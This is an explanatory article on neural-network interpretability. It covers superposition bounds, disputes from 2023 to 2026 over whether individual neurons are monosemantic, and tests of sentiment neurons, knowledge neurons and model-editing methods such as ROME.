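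They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day and has a single word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they need a second word that means "no sidewalk", and so use two words where "tree" would have been enough. Peng and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't prove that such basic features exist. Its conclusion is so strong that one could take it as evidence against the assumptions.

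### How many neurons sparse features need

Finding W is one problem, and reading f from an activation once W is known is another. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that developed in the mid-2000s, deals with the second. Its central result is that a layer of width

d ≥ Ck log(n/k)

where C is a constant, is enough to recover any k active features out of n exactly, if the directions are suitable. Random directions are, with high probability. One method that works, basis pursuit, chooses the f with the smallest total strength among all those that satisfy x = Wf. The width grows in proportion to the number of active features and only logarithmically with the number of possible ones.

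Basis pursuit has to solve an optimisation problem for every input, whereas a linear read-out multiplies the activations by a fixed list of weights for each feature and adds up the results. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved how wide a layer must be for linear read-outs to recover every combination of k features to within a fixed error. A width of order k² log n is enough, and one of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore nearly quadruples the width needed for a linear read-out, but only roughly doubles the width needed for basis pursuit.

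The number of neurons needed grows with the square of the number of active features because interference adds up. To keep the total error below ε with k features active, it is enough that no pair of directions overlaps by more than ε/k. With d neurons, the Welch bound keeps the largest overlap near or above 1/√d. For 4,096 features with 20 active and an error of at most ½, this condition limits the largest overlap to 0.025, which takes at least 1,151 neurons. Garg and colleagues show that a read-out whose weights for a feature differ from that feature's direction helps only a little, and that adding a bias and an activation function doesn't help much either.

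The same limit also applies to a neuron in the network's next layer when it picks out a single feature, and to the usual sparse autoencoder, which reads each of its components with a linear read-out and a nonlinearity. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, suggests that language models could store features too densely for such autoencoders to detect.

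Vompa also shows that the quadratic cost is a worst case. It comes from requiring success on every combination of features, including the few that interfere most. If the directions are random and the set of active features has nothing to do with them, a width of

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

keeps every reading within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ when there is no noise. This again grows in proportion to k. The constants are not small, however. For 4,096 features with 20 active, an error of ½ and a failure rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives about 2,180 neurons, more than four times the 512 in the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied. The formula is somewhat conservative, so a narrower layer might do.

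### Conditions nobody has verified in real networks

All these results assume that activations are exact sums of a few features, or such sums plus well-behaved noise. Nobody has shown that a language model's activations have this form, and the number of features active on a typical token is also unknown.

The conditions on the directions are just as hard to check, because they concern the true W, which researchers are trying to find. Random directions satisfy them, but the directions in a trained network are not random. When space was short, the toy models of Elhage and colleagues placed features that often occur together close to each other. Such features are the most likely to break the spark condition or to interfere more than Vompa's formula allows.

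The uniqueness theorems also require varied data. Natural text contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 20 features, and many combinations make no sense. Peng and colleagues note that if two features always occur together, no method can separate them from activations alone.

A theorem about the best possible dictionary applies to a trained one only if training comes close to that optimum. In an analysis reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that even the optimal sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions, in the settings they could solve exactly. Trained dictionaries also differ from one run to the next. Shi and colleagues add that finding a component with a recognisable label is not evidence that a theorem's assumptions hold.

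## What makes neurons fire and what they write

Researchers can also examine real neurons directly, usually by running a network on many images or texts, collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and looking for what they have in common. Between 2020 and 2023, studies of this kind convinced much of the field that single neurons are a poor unit of analysis. In October and November 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped write some of the early studies, challenged that conclusion, as did two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme.

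### A neuron for cats and cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described the most famous mixed neuron, number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* later brought this description to a wider public.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to show how such mixtures arise. One layer of InceptionV1 contained a neuron that detected cars. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues took this to be superposition. The network had apparently stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, and a later layer could recover it from them.

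The circuit was potentially much stronger evidence of superposition than the neuron, which could have become polysemantic in other ways. It would be superposition if a car signal went into a set of dog neurons and was later recovered from them.

### Meanings that change with the dataset

Inspecting the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated this with BERT, an early language model from Google. They found a pattern in the sentences from one collection of text that most strongly activated a neuron, but a different pattern for the same neuron when they used another collection. They called this an interpretability illusion.

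The hypothetical neuron that fires on citations, Korean text and HTTP requests would look like a citation neuron to someone who studied it only with journal articles, and like a Korean neuron to someone who used only Korean newspapers. Both would have seen a consistent set of examples.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the text collections, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. They found the same effect for linear combinations of neurons, so interpreting other directions instead of single neurons doesn't remove the problem.

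### Starting from a known property

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with more than 100 known properties of text, including its language, the part of speech of each word and the occupation of a person it mentions. They searched for the neurons that best identified each property in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

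Gurnee and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect a property of the text, and allowed each probe to read only k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 identifies French text almost perfectly, a single neuron is enough to detect French. Trying every set of k neurons would take too long, so they first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the property. For small k, they then used an exact algorithm to find the best subset. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated this until k neurons were left.

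They scored each probe on new text by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P, the precision, is the share of flagged examples that have the property, and R, the recall, is the share of examples with the property that the probe flags. If every firing of the hypothetical neuron counts as a detected citation, its precision is 57 per cent and its recall 100 per cent, which gives an F1 of 0.73. If only activations above 0.5 count, precision rises to 100 per cent, recall falls to 50 per cent, and F1 is 0.67.

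A neuron can score badly without being polysemantic. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, low precision with high recall could mean that the neuron mixes unrelated features or that it represents something broader than the property under test. A neuron for political text in general would be a poor detector of politicians' names, because it would also fire on the names of parties. The score also depends on the negative examples. If they are random words, a neuron for people's names will look like an excellent detector of politicians' names.

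Compound words, which took combinations of early neurons to identify, were one sign of superposition in the early layers. Another was statistical: the neurons there tended to have large weights and negative biases. Toy models in superposition have the same arrangement because a negative bias keeps a neuron from firing until the evidence for a feature is strong enough to exceed the interference. From such statistics, Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

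Gurnee and colleagues didn't claim that the middle-layer neurons for French or program code were monosemantic, and thought no available method could establish that they were. Larger models used fewer neurons per property on average, but while some properties gained a neuron of their own as models grew, others split into finer properties, and many stayed the same or changed without a pattern.

This method can find a neuron for a property that someone has thought of. It can't estimate what share of a model's neurons are readable, because the researchers chose the properties.

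### GPT-4 on every neuron of GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI attempted that estimate in 2023, in a project that Cammarata had started. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400), far too many for people to inspect, so they used GPT-4.

For each neuron, GPT-4 received passages in which the neuron was highly active, along with its activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The neuron's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

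Only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining roughly half the variance. A little over 1,000 reached 0.8. Bricken and colleagues' human rating of neurons in a one-layer model that same year was similarly discouraging, with a median score of 0 out of 14.

A neuron could score badly in this test because it has no single meaning, because GPT-4 failed to see its meaning, or because GPT-4 described it well but then predicted its activations badly from that description. Bills and colleagues' percentage therefore depends on both the neurons and the 2023 version of GPT-4.

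### Cammarata's rereading

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the canonical evidence. He calls the essay an informal "working hypothesis", and it has not been peer reviewed. It concerns a line of research at his employer, Goodfire, which was valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

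He begins with the cat-and-car neuron. After years of seeing its top images, he writes, he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they could have in common, and saw that it was a V shape, found in both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle. If that is right, the neuron should respond to other V shapes unrelated to cats or cars. It does respond to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

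These examples are the best evidence for the new reading, because nobody would have predicted a pool table from the old description. The cat legs fit less obviously. According to HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common underlying feature. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron detects V shapes and only happens to find them on cats and cars. One could test which claim is right by comparing the neuron's response to a plain drawing of a V with its response to a cat whose face doesn't form one. If cats and cars activate it much more strongly than other V shapes do, someone could still reasonably say the neuron has several meanings that share a shape.

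Cammarata also withdraws the car circuit, which he and Olah found in 2019. They had assumed that later neurons read the car back out of the dog neurons, but he now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He says it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. This removes an important piece of evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but it doesn't affect the evidence from language models, such as Gurnee and colleagues' findings on compound words.

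### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes that most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization rather than from superposition. During training, a neuron starts with one meaning and adds others, each extending an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the trained neuron would find fragments of words alongside a phrase about home repairs.

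Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and some web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and he reports a similar connection for the translated Bengali.

Superposition can put related features together. In the crowded toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that often occur together were placed close to each other. Superposition is therefore less sharply opposed to generalization than Cammarata suggests. He describes the two as opposites in some ways, because generalization puts similar things together and superposition puts unrelated things together. A neuron with related meanings can still belong to a layer that represents more features than it has neurons. Cammarata's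 cases count against arbitrary packing, which is only one form of superposition.

### Why 1.7 and 90 per cent don't compare

Cammarata and his colleagues also audited language models. One of them was Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its audit counted neuron poles rather than neurons. In the standard MLP block, a neuron's activation is never far below zero. Qwen3 and most other recent language models use a variant called SwiGLU, in which the activation is a product of two readings of the residual stream:

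a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here h is the residual-stream vector, and g and u are two sets of weights. SiLU returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, and roughly zero when it is large and negative, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly active in two ways, positive and negative. These are called its poles, and they often have different meanings.

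Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. Hindustan Times also gives a figure for GPT-2 XL, the model Bills and colleagues studied.

| Audit | Units examined | What a unit had to do | Share |
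|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Match GPT-4's predictions from a short description, with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata's re-audit, 2026 (Hindustan Times) | 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL | Have one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Poles in Qwen3-32B | Have one main job, with small offshoots allowed | About 90% |

Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, warns that the figures in the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent are not directly comparable. The re-audit of GPT-2 XL supports him, because the model is the same and the sampling error for a random sample of 500 is only about four percentage points either way. Almost all of the difference between 1.7 and 70 per cent must therefore come from better tools and an easier test.

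The main difference between the tests is that the 2023 one required a description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, while the 2026 one required only that the neuron have a main meaning. The hypothetical citation neuron would pass the 2026 test because all of its activations above 0.5 are on citations. Its score on a test like the 2023 one would depend on the simulator. If GPT-4 recognised every citation but couldn't tell how strongly the neuron would respond to each, the correlation over random text would be about 0.81. If GPT-4 also missed half of the citations, the correlation would be 0.57, and the neuron would count as a failure.

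Cammarata writes that the share of neurons with one job depends heavily on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. In the samples he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations, though he notes that these samples were small. Auditors also have to choose whether "strong" means the top few per cent of a neuron's firings or those above some fraction of its maximum. For a neuron with many weak firings and a few very strong ones, the two definitions give quite different examples.

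An auditor also has to decide what counts as one meaning. Cammarata's example is closely related idioms in two languages, which could count as one or two. He doesn't think much depends on the choice, and says he included an overall number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

Finally, counting poles instead of neurons makes the results look cleaner. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have two such poles. Even these neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

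The gap is still more than a matter of definitions. Cammarata found that some of the Titanic neuron's "unrelated jobs" were cases in which the next word was going to be "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the text before each token. An explanation based on the preceding text would fail on those tokens no matter how good the model that wrote it was. Some neurons probably failed in 2023 for similar reasons.

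### How loose a standard

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-authored the Pythia study, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The history of the "iy" neuron explains how its meanings came together, but anyone who wants to use the neuron still has to deal with several meanings. A researcher who treats it as a detector of the letters "iy" will be puzzled when it fires on "do it yourself", and one who switches it off to suppress talk of home repairs will also interfere with the model's handling of some spellings.

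A loose standard also makes it easier to find unity where there is none. An ingenious auditor can connect almost any two things, and a language model asked for a common theme will usually supply one. As a control, one could mix the strongest inputs of two randomly chosen neurons and see how often auditors still report one main job. If they rarely did, the 90 per cent figure would be much stronger evidence of unity. Predictions about new inputs, like the pool table, also help check whether the unity is real.

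*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a later Goodfire paper, is more cautious than the essay. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues find that most neurons have either a single group of functions or one dominant group, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic and that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept.

Nanda's other objection, which Hindustan Times reports, is that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a full picture. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but the earlier layer in which each feature has its own pair of neurons works the same way. A combination of neurons could represent a feature that can't be guessed from their individual labels.

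This is also why the audits don't refute superposition. They count the neurons that have a meaning, not the features that lack a neuron of their own. The earlier layer with 448 clean neurons out of 512 would score 87.5 per cent in a count like Cammarata's, although 3,648 features share the other 64 neurons. An auditor would find those 64 uninterpretable, but they make up 12.5 per cent of the layer, and the share of poles that Cammarata doesn't understand is much smaller. So if Qwen3-32B does represent far more features than it has neurons, most of the extra ones must be in weak activations or in combinations of neurons that look clean, and an audit of each neuron's strongest firings would miss both.

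*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to interpret than explanations based on principal components. Cammarata could reply that old architectures learned badly, which is how he explains InceptionV1's messy late layers, so the result is weak evidence about Qwen3.

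### What a neuron adds

All of these studies describe a neuron by the inputs that make it fire. A neuron also has an output, which is its activation times the vector w (its column of W₂), so the output's direction is the same on every input, apart from its sign. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 23 November 2026) proposes reading neurons by w as well.

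Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards outputting "John". Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an automatically generated description of when it fires doesn't mention what the two prompts have in common.

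To see how a vector can "add John", it helps to begin at the end of the model. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score by multiplying the final residual-stream vector by a list of weights for that token. If the weights for "John" are v, a neuron with activation a changes the score for "John" directly by

a (v · w)

leaving aside a rescaling step just before the output. Suppose that v · w is −0.5 and the activation is −3. The score then rises by 1.5, which multiplies the odds of "John" against any token whose score hasn't changed by about 4.5. The John neuron works through its negative pole like this. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds −w.

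Researchers can describe a neuron's output in words by computing this product for every token in the vocabulary and listing the tokens with the highest scores. This method is called the logit lens, and it works best near the end of the model. In the middle, later layers still process what the neuron adds, so its direct effect on the scores may not predict its final effect well.

Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with a newer tool, the J-lens. It appears to be the technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. That technique identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at any point in its processing, even if they never appear in its output. Applied to a neuron, such a lens shows which concepts the neuron's vector makes the model more ready to put into words.

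### How often a neuron adds two things

With this method, Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. If output vectors were arbitrary mixtures of features, a lens should often have shown two unrelated sets of words for the same vector.

This percentage measures something different from what Cammarata studied. Shone and Dunlap count cases in which a neuron adds two concepts at the same time, so they don't count the John neuron, which fires in two unrelated contexts. A network can therefore have many neurons with mixed inputs and very few with mixed outputs. This might be common, because a neuron that adds "John" is useful in any context where the next word is likely to be "John".

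That gives someone who wants to know why the model wrote "John" a good part of the answer. But a researcher looking for signs of hacking couldn't rely on the neuron, because its activation doesn't reveal whether the text is about passwords or the Bible. One could also object that John the Ripper and John the Evangelist are two concepts that happen to share a name, in which case the neuron represents a word rather than a concept. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* raised the same issue for inputs.

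The J-lens also limits the finding. If it is indeed the technique from July, it shows only what a model could put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe such representations as a privileged set on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing". A neuron could write a vector that combines one concept the lens can show with a signal for some later computation that can't be put into words. The neuron would then count as clean because the lens would show only the concept. A list of top words also leaves out the vector's smaller components, the same problem that weak activations raise.

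### The same meaning at different depths

Shone and Dunlap's second finding concerns layers. Researchers moved away from neurons partly because of evidence that a model's representations change from layer to layer. If they change enough, the same vector could mean "John" in layer 10 and something else in layer 20, so a label for a neuron's output would hold only at that neuron's layer.

The residual stream carries a vector forward, but nothing in the architecture forces later modules to read it the same way as earlier ones. Shone and Dunlap therefore tested their hypotheses with interventions as well as the lens, switching neurons off and moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They conclude that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons write in what they call "an approximately fixed basis".

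Moving a neuron's output vector to another layer is a useful check on the lens, because the model's behaviour then shows whether the vector still has the same effect. If the result holds in other models, researchers could directly compare the outputs of neurons at different depths. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat each neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed push in one direction that the model applies only in certain contexts. On this view, a neuron can fire on quite varied inputs and still have a clear role, as long as the same push is useful for all of them.

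## Sentiment neurons and knowledge neurons put to the test

A neuron can have a clear role in a network without being where the network stores a concept. Two well-known papers made the stronger claim that particular neurons do store one. The first was about a single unit that tracks sentiment, and the second was about small groups of neurons that express facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. Both papers relied on interventions, in which researchers set a neuron's activation to a chosen value and see how the output changes. Later work tested these claims more rigorously.

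### One unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. It read text one byte at a time, and its list had 4,096 entries, or units. Its only training task was to predict the next byte, and it had no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

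Radford and colleagues then ran labelled reviews through the model, recorded the units' values at the end of each review, and trained a simple classifier on those values to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. When labelled examples were scarce, the classifier did better with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful units to zero, which suggested that most units were irrelevant to the task. One unit mattered far more than the others. Its final values on IMDB film reviews formed two clearly separated clusters, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones.

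A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the IMDB test reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88 per cent. Radford and colleagues took the small difference as a sign that this unit held almost all the information the model retained about sentiment.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison. The other 4,095 units would add little if they contained no information about sentiment, but also if they repeated what the sentiment unit already provided. Removing the sentiment unit distinguishes these cases. Donnelly and Roegiest did this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), and the classifier performed about as well without it. They also found that 100 random units gave better results than the sentiment unit alone. So a lot of the information about sentiment was available elsewhere in the model.

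The unit also affected what the model wrote. When Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 during text generation, the model wrote mostly praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and when they fixed it at −1, the model wrote mostly complaints. Some of the negative samples still contained favourable sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest that this might reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) later used the same method to control the tone of fake reviews.

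Donnelly and Roegiest's removal test is about reading sentiment from the units. It doesn't show whether the language model needs the sentiment unit to keep a review consistently positive or negative. Testing that would require disabling the unit while the model writes and checking whether the tone becomes inconsistent.

It isn't surprising that sentiment got its own unit. Radford and colleagues point out that sentiment probably helps a lot in predicting the text of a review, and that an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which could encourage concepts to line up with single units. ReLUs also act on each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect individual neurons in ReLU networks to be meaningful. In the toy model of Scherlis and colleagues, the most important features get their own dimensions and only the less important ones share. Few features could be more important than sentiment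 for a model trained only on product reviews. The sentiment unit is close to a best case for reading single neurons, so we can infer little from it about how a general-purpose model would represent something rarer.

### Finding the neurons for a fact

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons in BERT that express particular facts. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". Their data contained 27,738 facts, with about nine differently worded prompts for each.

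For each prompt, every neuron gets an attribution score. Let w be the neuron's normal activation on the prompt and P(z) the probability that BERT gives to the correct answer when the researchers set the activation to z. The score is

Attr = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. In words, the activation rises gradually from zero to its normal value, and the score adds up the changes in probability along the way. In practice, the researchers approximate the integral with 20 steps.

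Since only one neuron changes, the integral equals P(w) − P(0). The attribution score is therefore an estimate of how much probability the answer would lose if that neuron alone were set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 60 per cent normally and 50 per cent with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.1.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score above one-fifth of the highest score. They then keep only those that exceed this threshold for a large share of the fact's prompts, initially 70 per cent. This second filter removes neurons that respond to the wording of one prompt rather than to the fact, on the assumption that differently worded prompts share only the fact.

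The researchers found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, but they had adjusted the 70 per cent threshold until the average fell between two and five. The average therefore doesn't show how compactly BERT stores facts, because a looser threshold would have produced longer lists.

The overlap between the lists is more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. So some of these neurons seem to be tied to the relation "capital of" rather than to any particular capital. The low figure for different relations suggests that the neurons are specific, but a neuron that promotes the same answer in different facts would hardly affect this average, because two facts picked at random rarely have the same answer.

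### Suppressing, amplifying and rewriting

Dai and colleagues set the knowledge neurons of each fact to zero, and the probability of the correct answer fell by 29.03 per cent on average. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31.17 per cent. When they instead picked neurons for their high activations, zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.47 per cent and doubling them lowered it by 1.27 per cent.

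These percentages are relative, so an answer with a probability of 60 per cent would fall to about 43 per cent and would often still be BERT's first choice. The suppression test is also partly circular, because the attribution score already selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability of the answer. Doubling the activations is a better test, because the score covers only activations between zero and the normal value.

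The neurons also responded to facts in text that wasn't used to find them. Dai and colleagues collected web pages through Bing and hid a word in each. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both halves of a fact (with the answer hidden), 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the first half, and −0.018 on random texts. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on sentences that called Dublin the capital and largest city. They were much less active on a sentence that called it an iconic destination, which suggests that they respond to something more specific than Ireland and Dublin appearing together.

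In another experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to replace facts. For each of a fact's top neurons, they changed the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream from v to

v − t + 8t′

where t and t′ are the embeddings of the old and the new answer. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, and the old answer lost its place in 48.5 per cent. The same edit to the same number of random neurons succeeded in 0.0 per cent and dislodged the old answer in 4.7 per cent.

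The comparison with random neurons shows that the chosen neurons are active on prompts that require the fact, but not that the fact was stored in them. The researchers supplied the new answer themselves, and any neuron that fires strongly on those prompts would be a good place to insert it.

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the output vectors of 20 neurons. They measured the effect by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

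| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation, before and after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | +10.1% |

The edits were fairly specific, but they erased the least for citizenship, the relation BERT predicted best. BERT's perplexity on citizenship was 28 before the edit, and afterward it was still much lower than the original perplexities for birthplace and occupation. Dai and colleagues describe both editing experiments as a proof of concept.

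### The same search finds grammar

If the search for knowledge neurons finds where a model stores facts, it should give different results for something that isn't a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the search to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses", and searched BERT for neurons that help it predict the right word.

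The search found two neurons. One, in layer 9, appeared on the list for every pair of a noun with "these" or "those". The other, in layer 10, appeared for 93 per cent of pairs with "this" and 75 per cent of pairs with "that". Neither appeared for pairs of the opposite grammatical number. These grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the knowledge neurons and, by Dai and colleagues' measures, were about as localised.

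Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely. The effect extended to words that had not been used in the search, including "two", "both" and "several". But it also made "scattered" less likely, although that word doesn't require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is grammatical) and just appears more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

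Suppressing the neurons changed BERT's probabilities but mostly left its choices unchanged. On the four sets of sentences tested, the share of correct choices fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points, from at least 97 per cent. Editing knowledge neurons was no more effective at changing a model's answers to factual questions. In an evaluation by Yao and colleagues, which Niu and colleagues cite, the edits produced the intended answer in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

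Niu and colleagues also examined ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method by Meng and colleagues that changes the weights of an MLP block instead of the activations of a few neurons. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, ROME made the model give the new answer to the original prompt 96 to 100 per cent of the time. Niu and colleagues then asked whether the model had learned anything beyond the new answer.

After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But when it continued sentences about the two cities, it still called Ottawa the capital of Canada and Rome the capital of Italy. Another edit replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" in a sentence about whom to see for a toothache. The model then recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Across larger sets of facts, the editing method ROME scored much lower on tests that reversed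 the facts or used synonyms than on the original prompts. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

The tests differ in how much they prove. The failure with synonyms is serious for the claim that the edit changed a fact, since anyone who knows what a toothache is knows that it is tooth pain. The failure of symmetry is weaker evidence. A model might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, so that editing one wouldn't change the other, and both could still count as knowledge. Finding neurons for grammar doesn't make the neurons for facts any less factual, but it does undermine the idea that the method picks out a special kind of neuron. The attribution score finds whatever raises the probability of a particular word, whether that word is correct because of geography or because of grammar.

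### Facts spread over readable neurons

Shone and Dunlap also used their method, which interprets neurons by their outputs, to study factual recall. They report that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap describe recall as running through several interpretable paths.

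A model can still recall a fact after losing any one of the neurons that support it. Suppose the correct answer has only one serious rival, ten neurons each add 1 to the correct answer's score, and the rest of the model puts the rival ahead by 4. The correct answer then leads by 6 and has a probability of 99.8 per cent. Switching off one neuron lowers this only to 99.3 per cent. The model's answer changes once seven neurons are off, and with all ten off, the probability of the correct answer is 1.8 per cent.

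The attribution score of Dai and colleagues would be about 0.004 for each of these ten neurons, or 0.04 in total, but removing all ten together causes a drop of 0.98. Measuring neurons one at a time can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a group, especially when the model gives its answer a high probability.

A readable neuron needn't be dedicated to a particular fact. One Llama neuron, for example, promotes "John" for both John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. An attribution search on the Gospel fact could well select this neuron, and differently worded prompts about the Gospel wouldn't then filter it out, because it would be active on all of them. It would still be wrong to call it a neuron for the authorship of the fourth Gospel, and switching it off would also make the model less likely to name the password cracker.

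Researchers can still trace how the model recalls a fact by reading the neurons' contributions one by one and seeing how they combine, but switching off a neuron or two usually won't delete the fact.

However, "related to the fact" is a fairly loose standard. Many neurons active on a prompt about the Gospels will have something to do with Christianity, whether or not they help produce the answer. The finding means most if the neurons that change the answer are related to the fact more often than other neurons that are equally active on the same prompt.

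### Correlated, sufficient, necessary

People who say that a neuron "holds" a concept may mean that its activation correlates with the concept, that changing the neuron changes how the model handles the concept, or that the model can't handle the concept without it. These claims need different evidence, and each can be true when the next is false.

**Correlation** is the weakest of the three. On texts not used to find the neuron, its activation must separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it that are similar enough to make the test hard. The sentiment unit passes on reviews, and Dai and colleagues' web texts are a good test of this kind for knowledge neurons. But a neuron that passes may have no causal effect. According to Niu and colleagues, when Huang and colleagues (2023) reassessed GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, even the most confident descriptions had high error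 rates, and interventions based on them had little or no causal effect.

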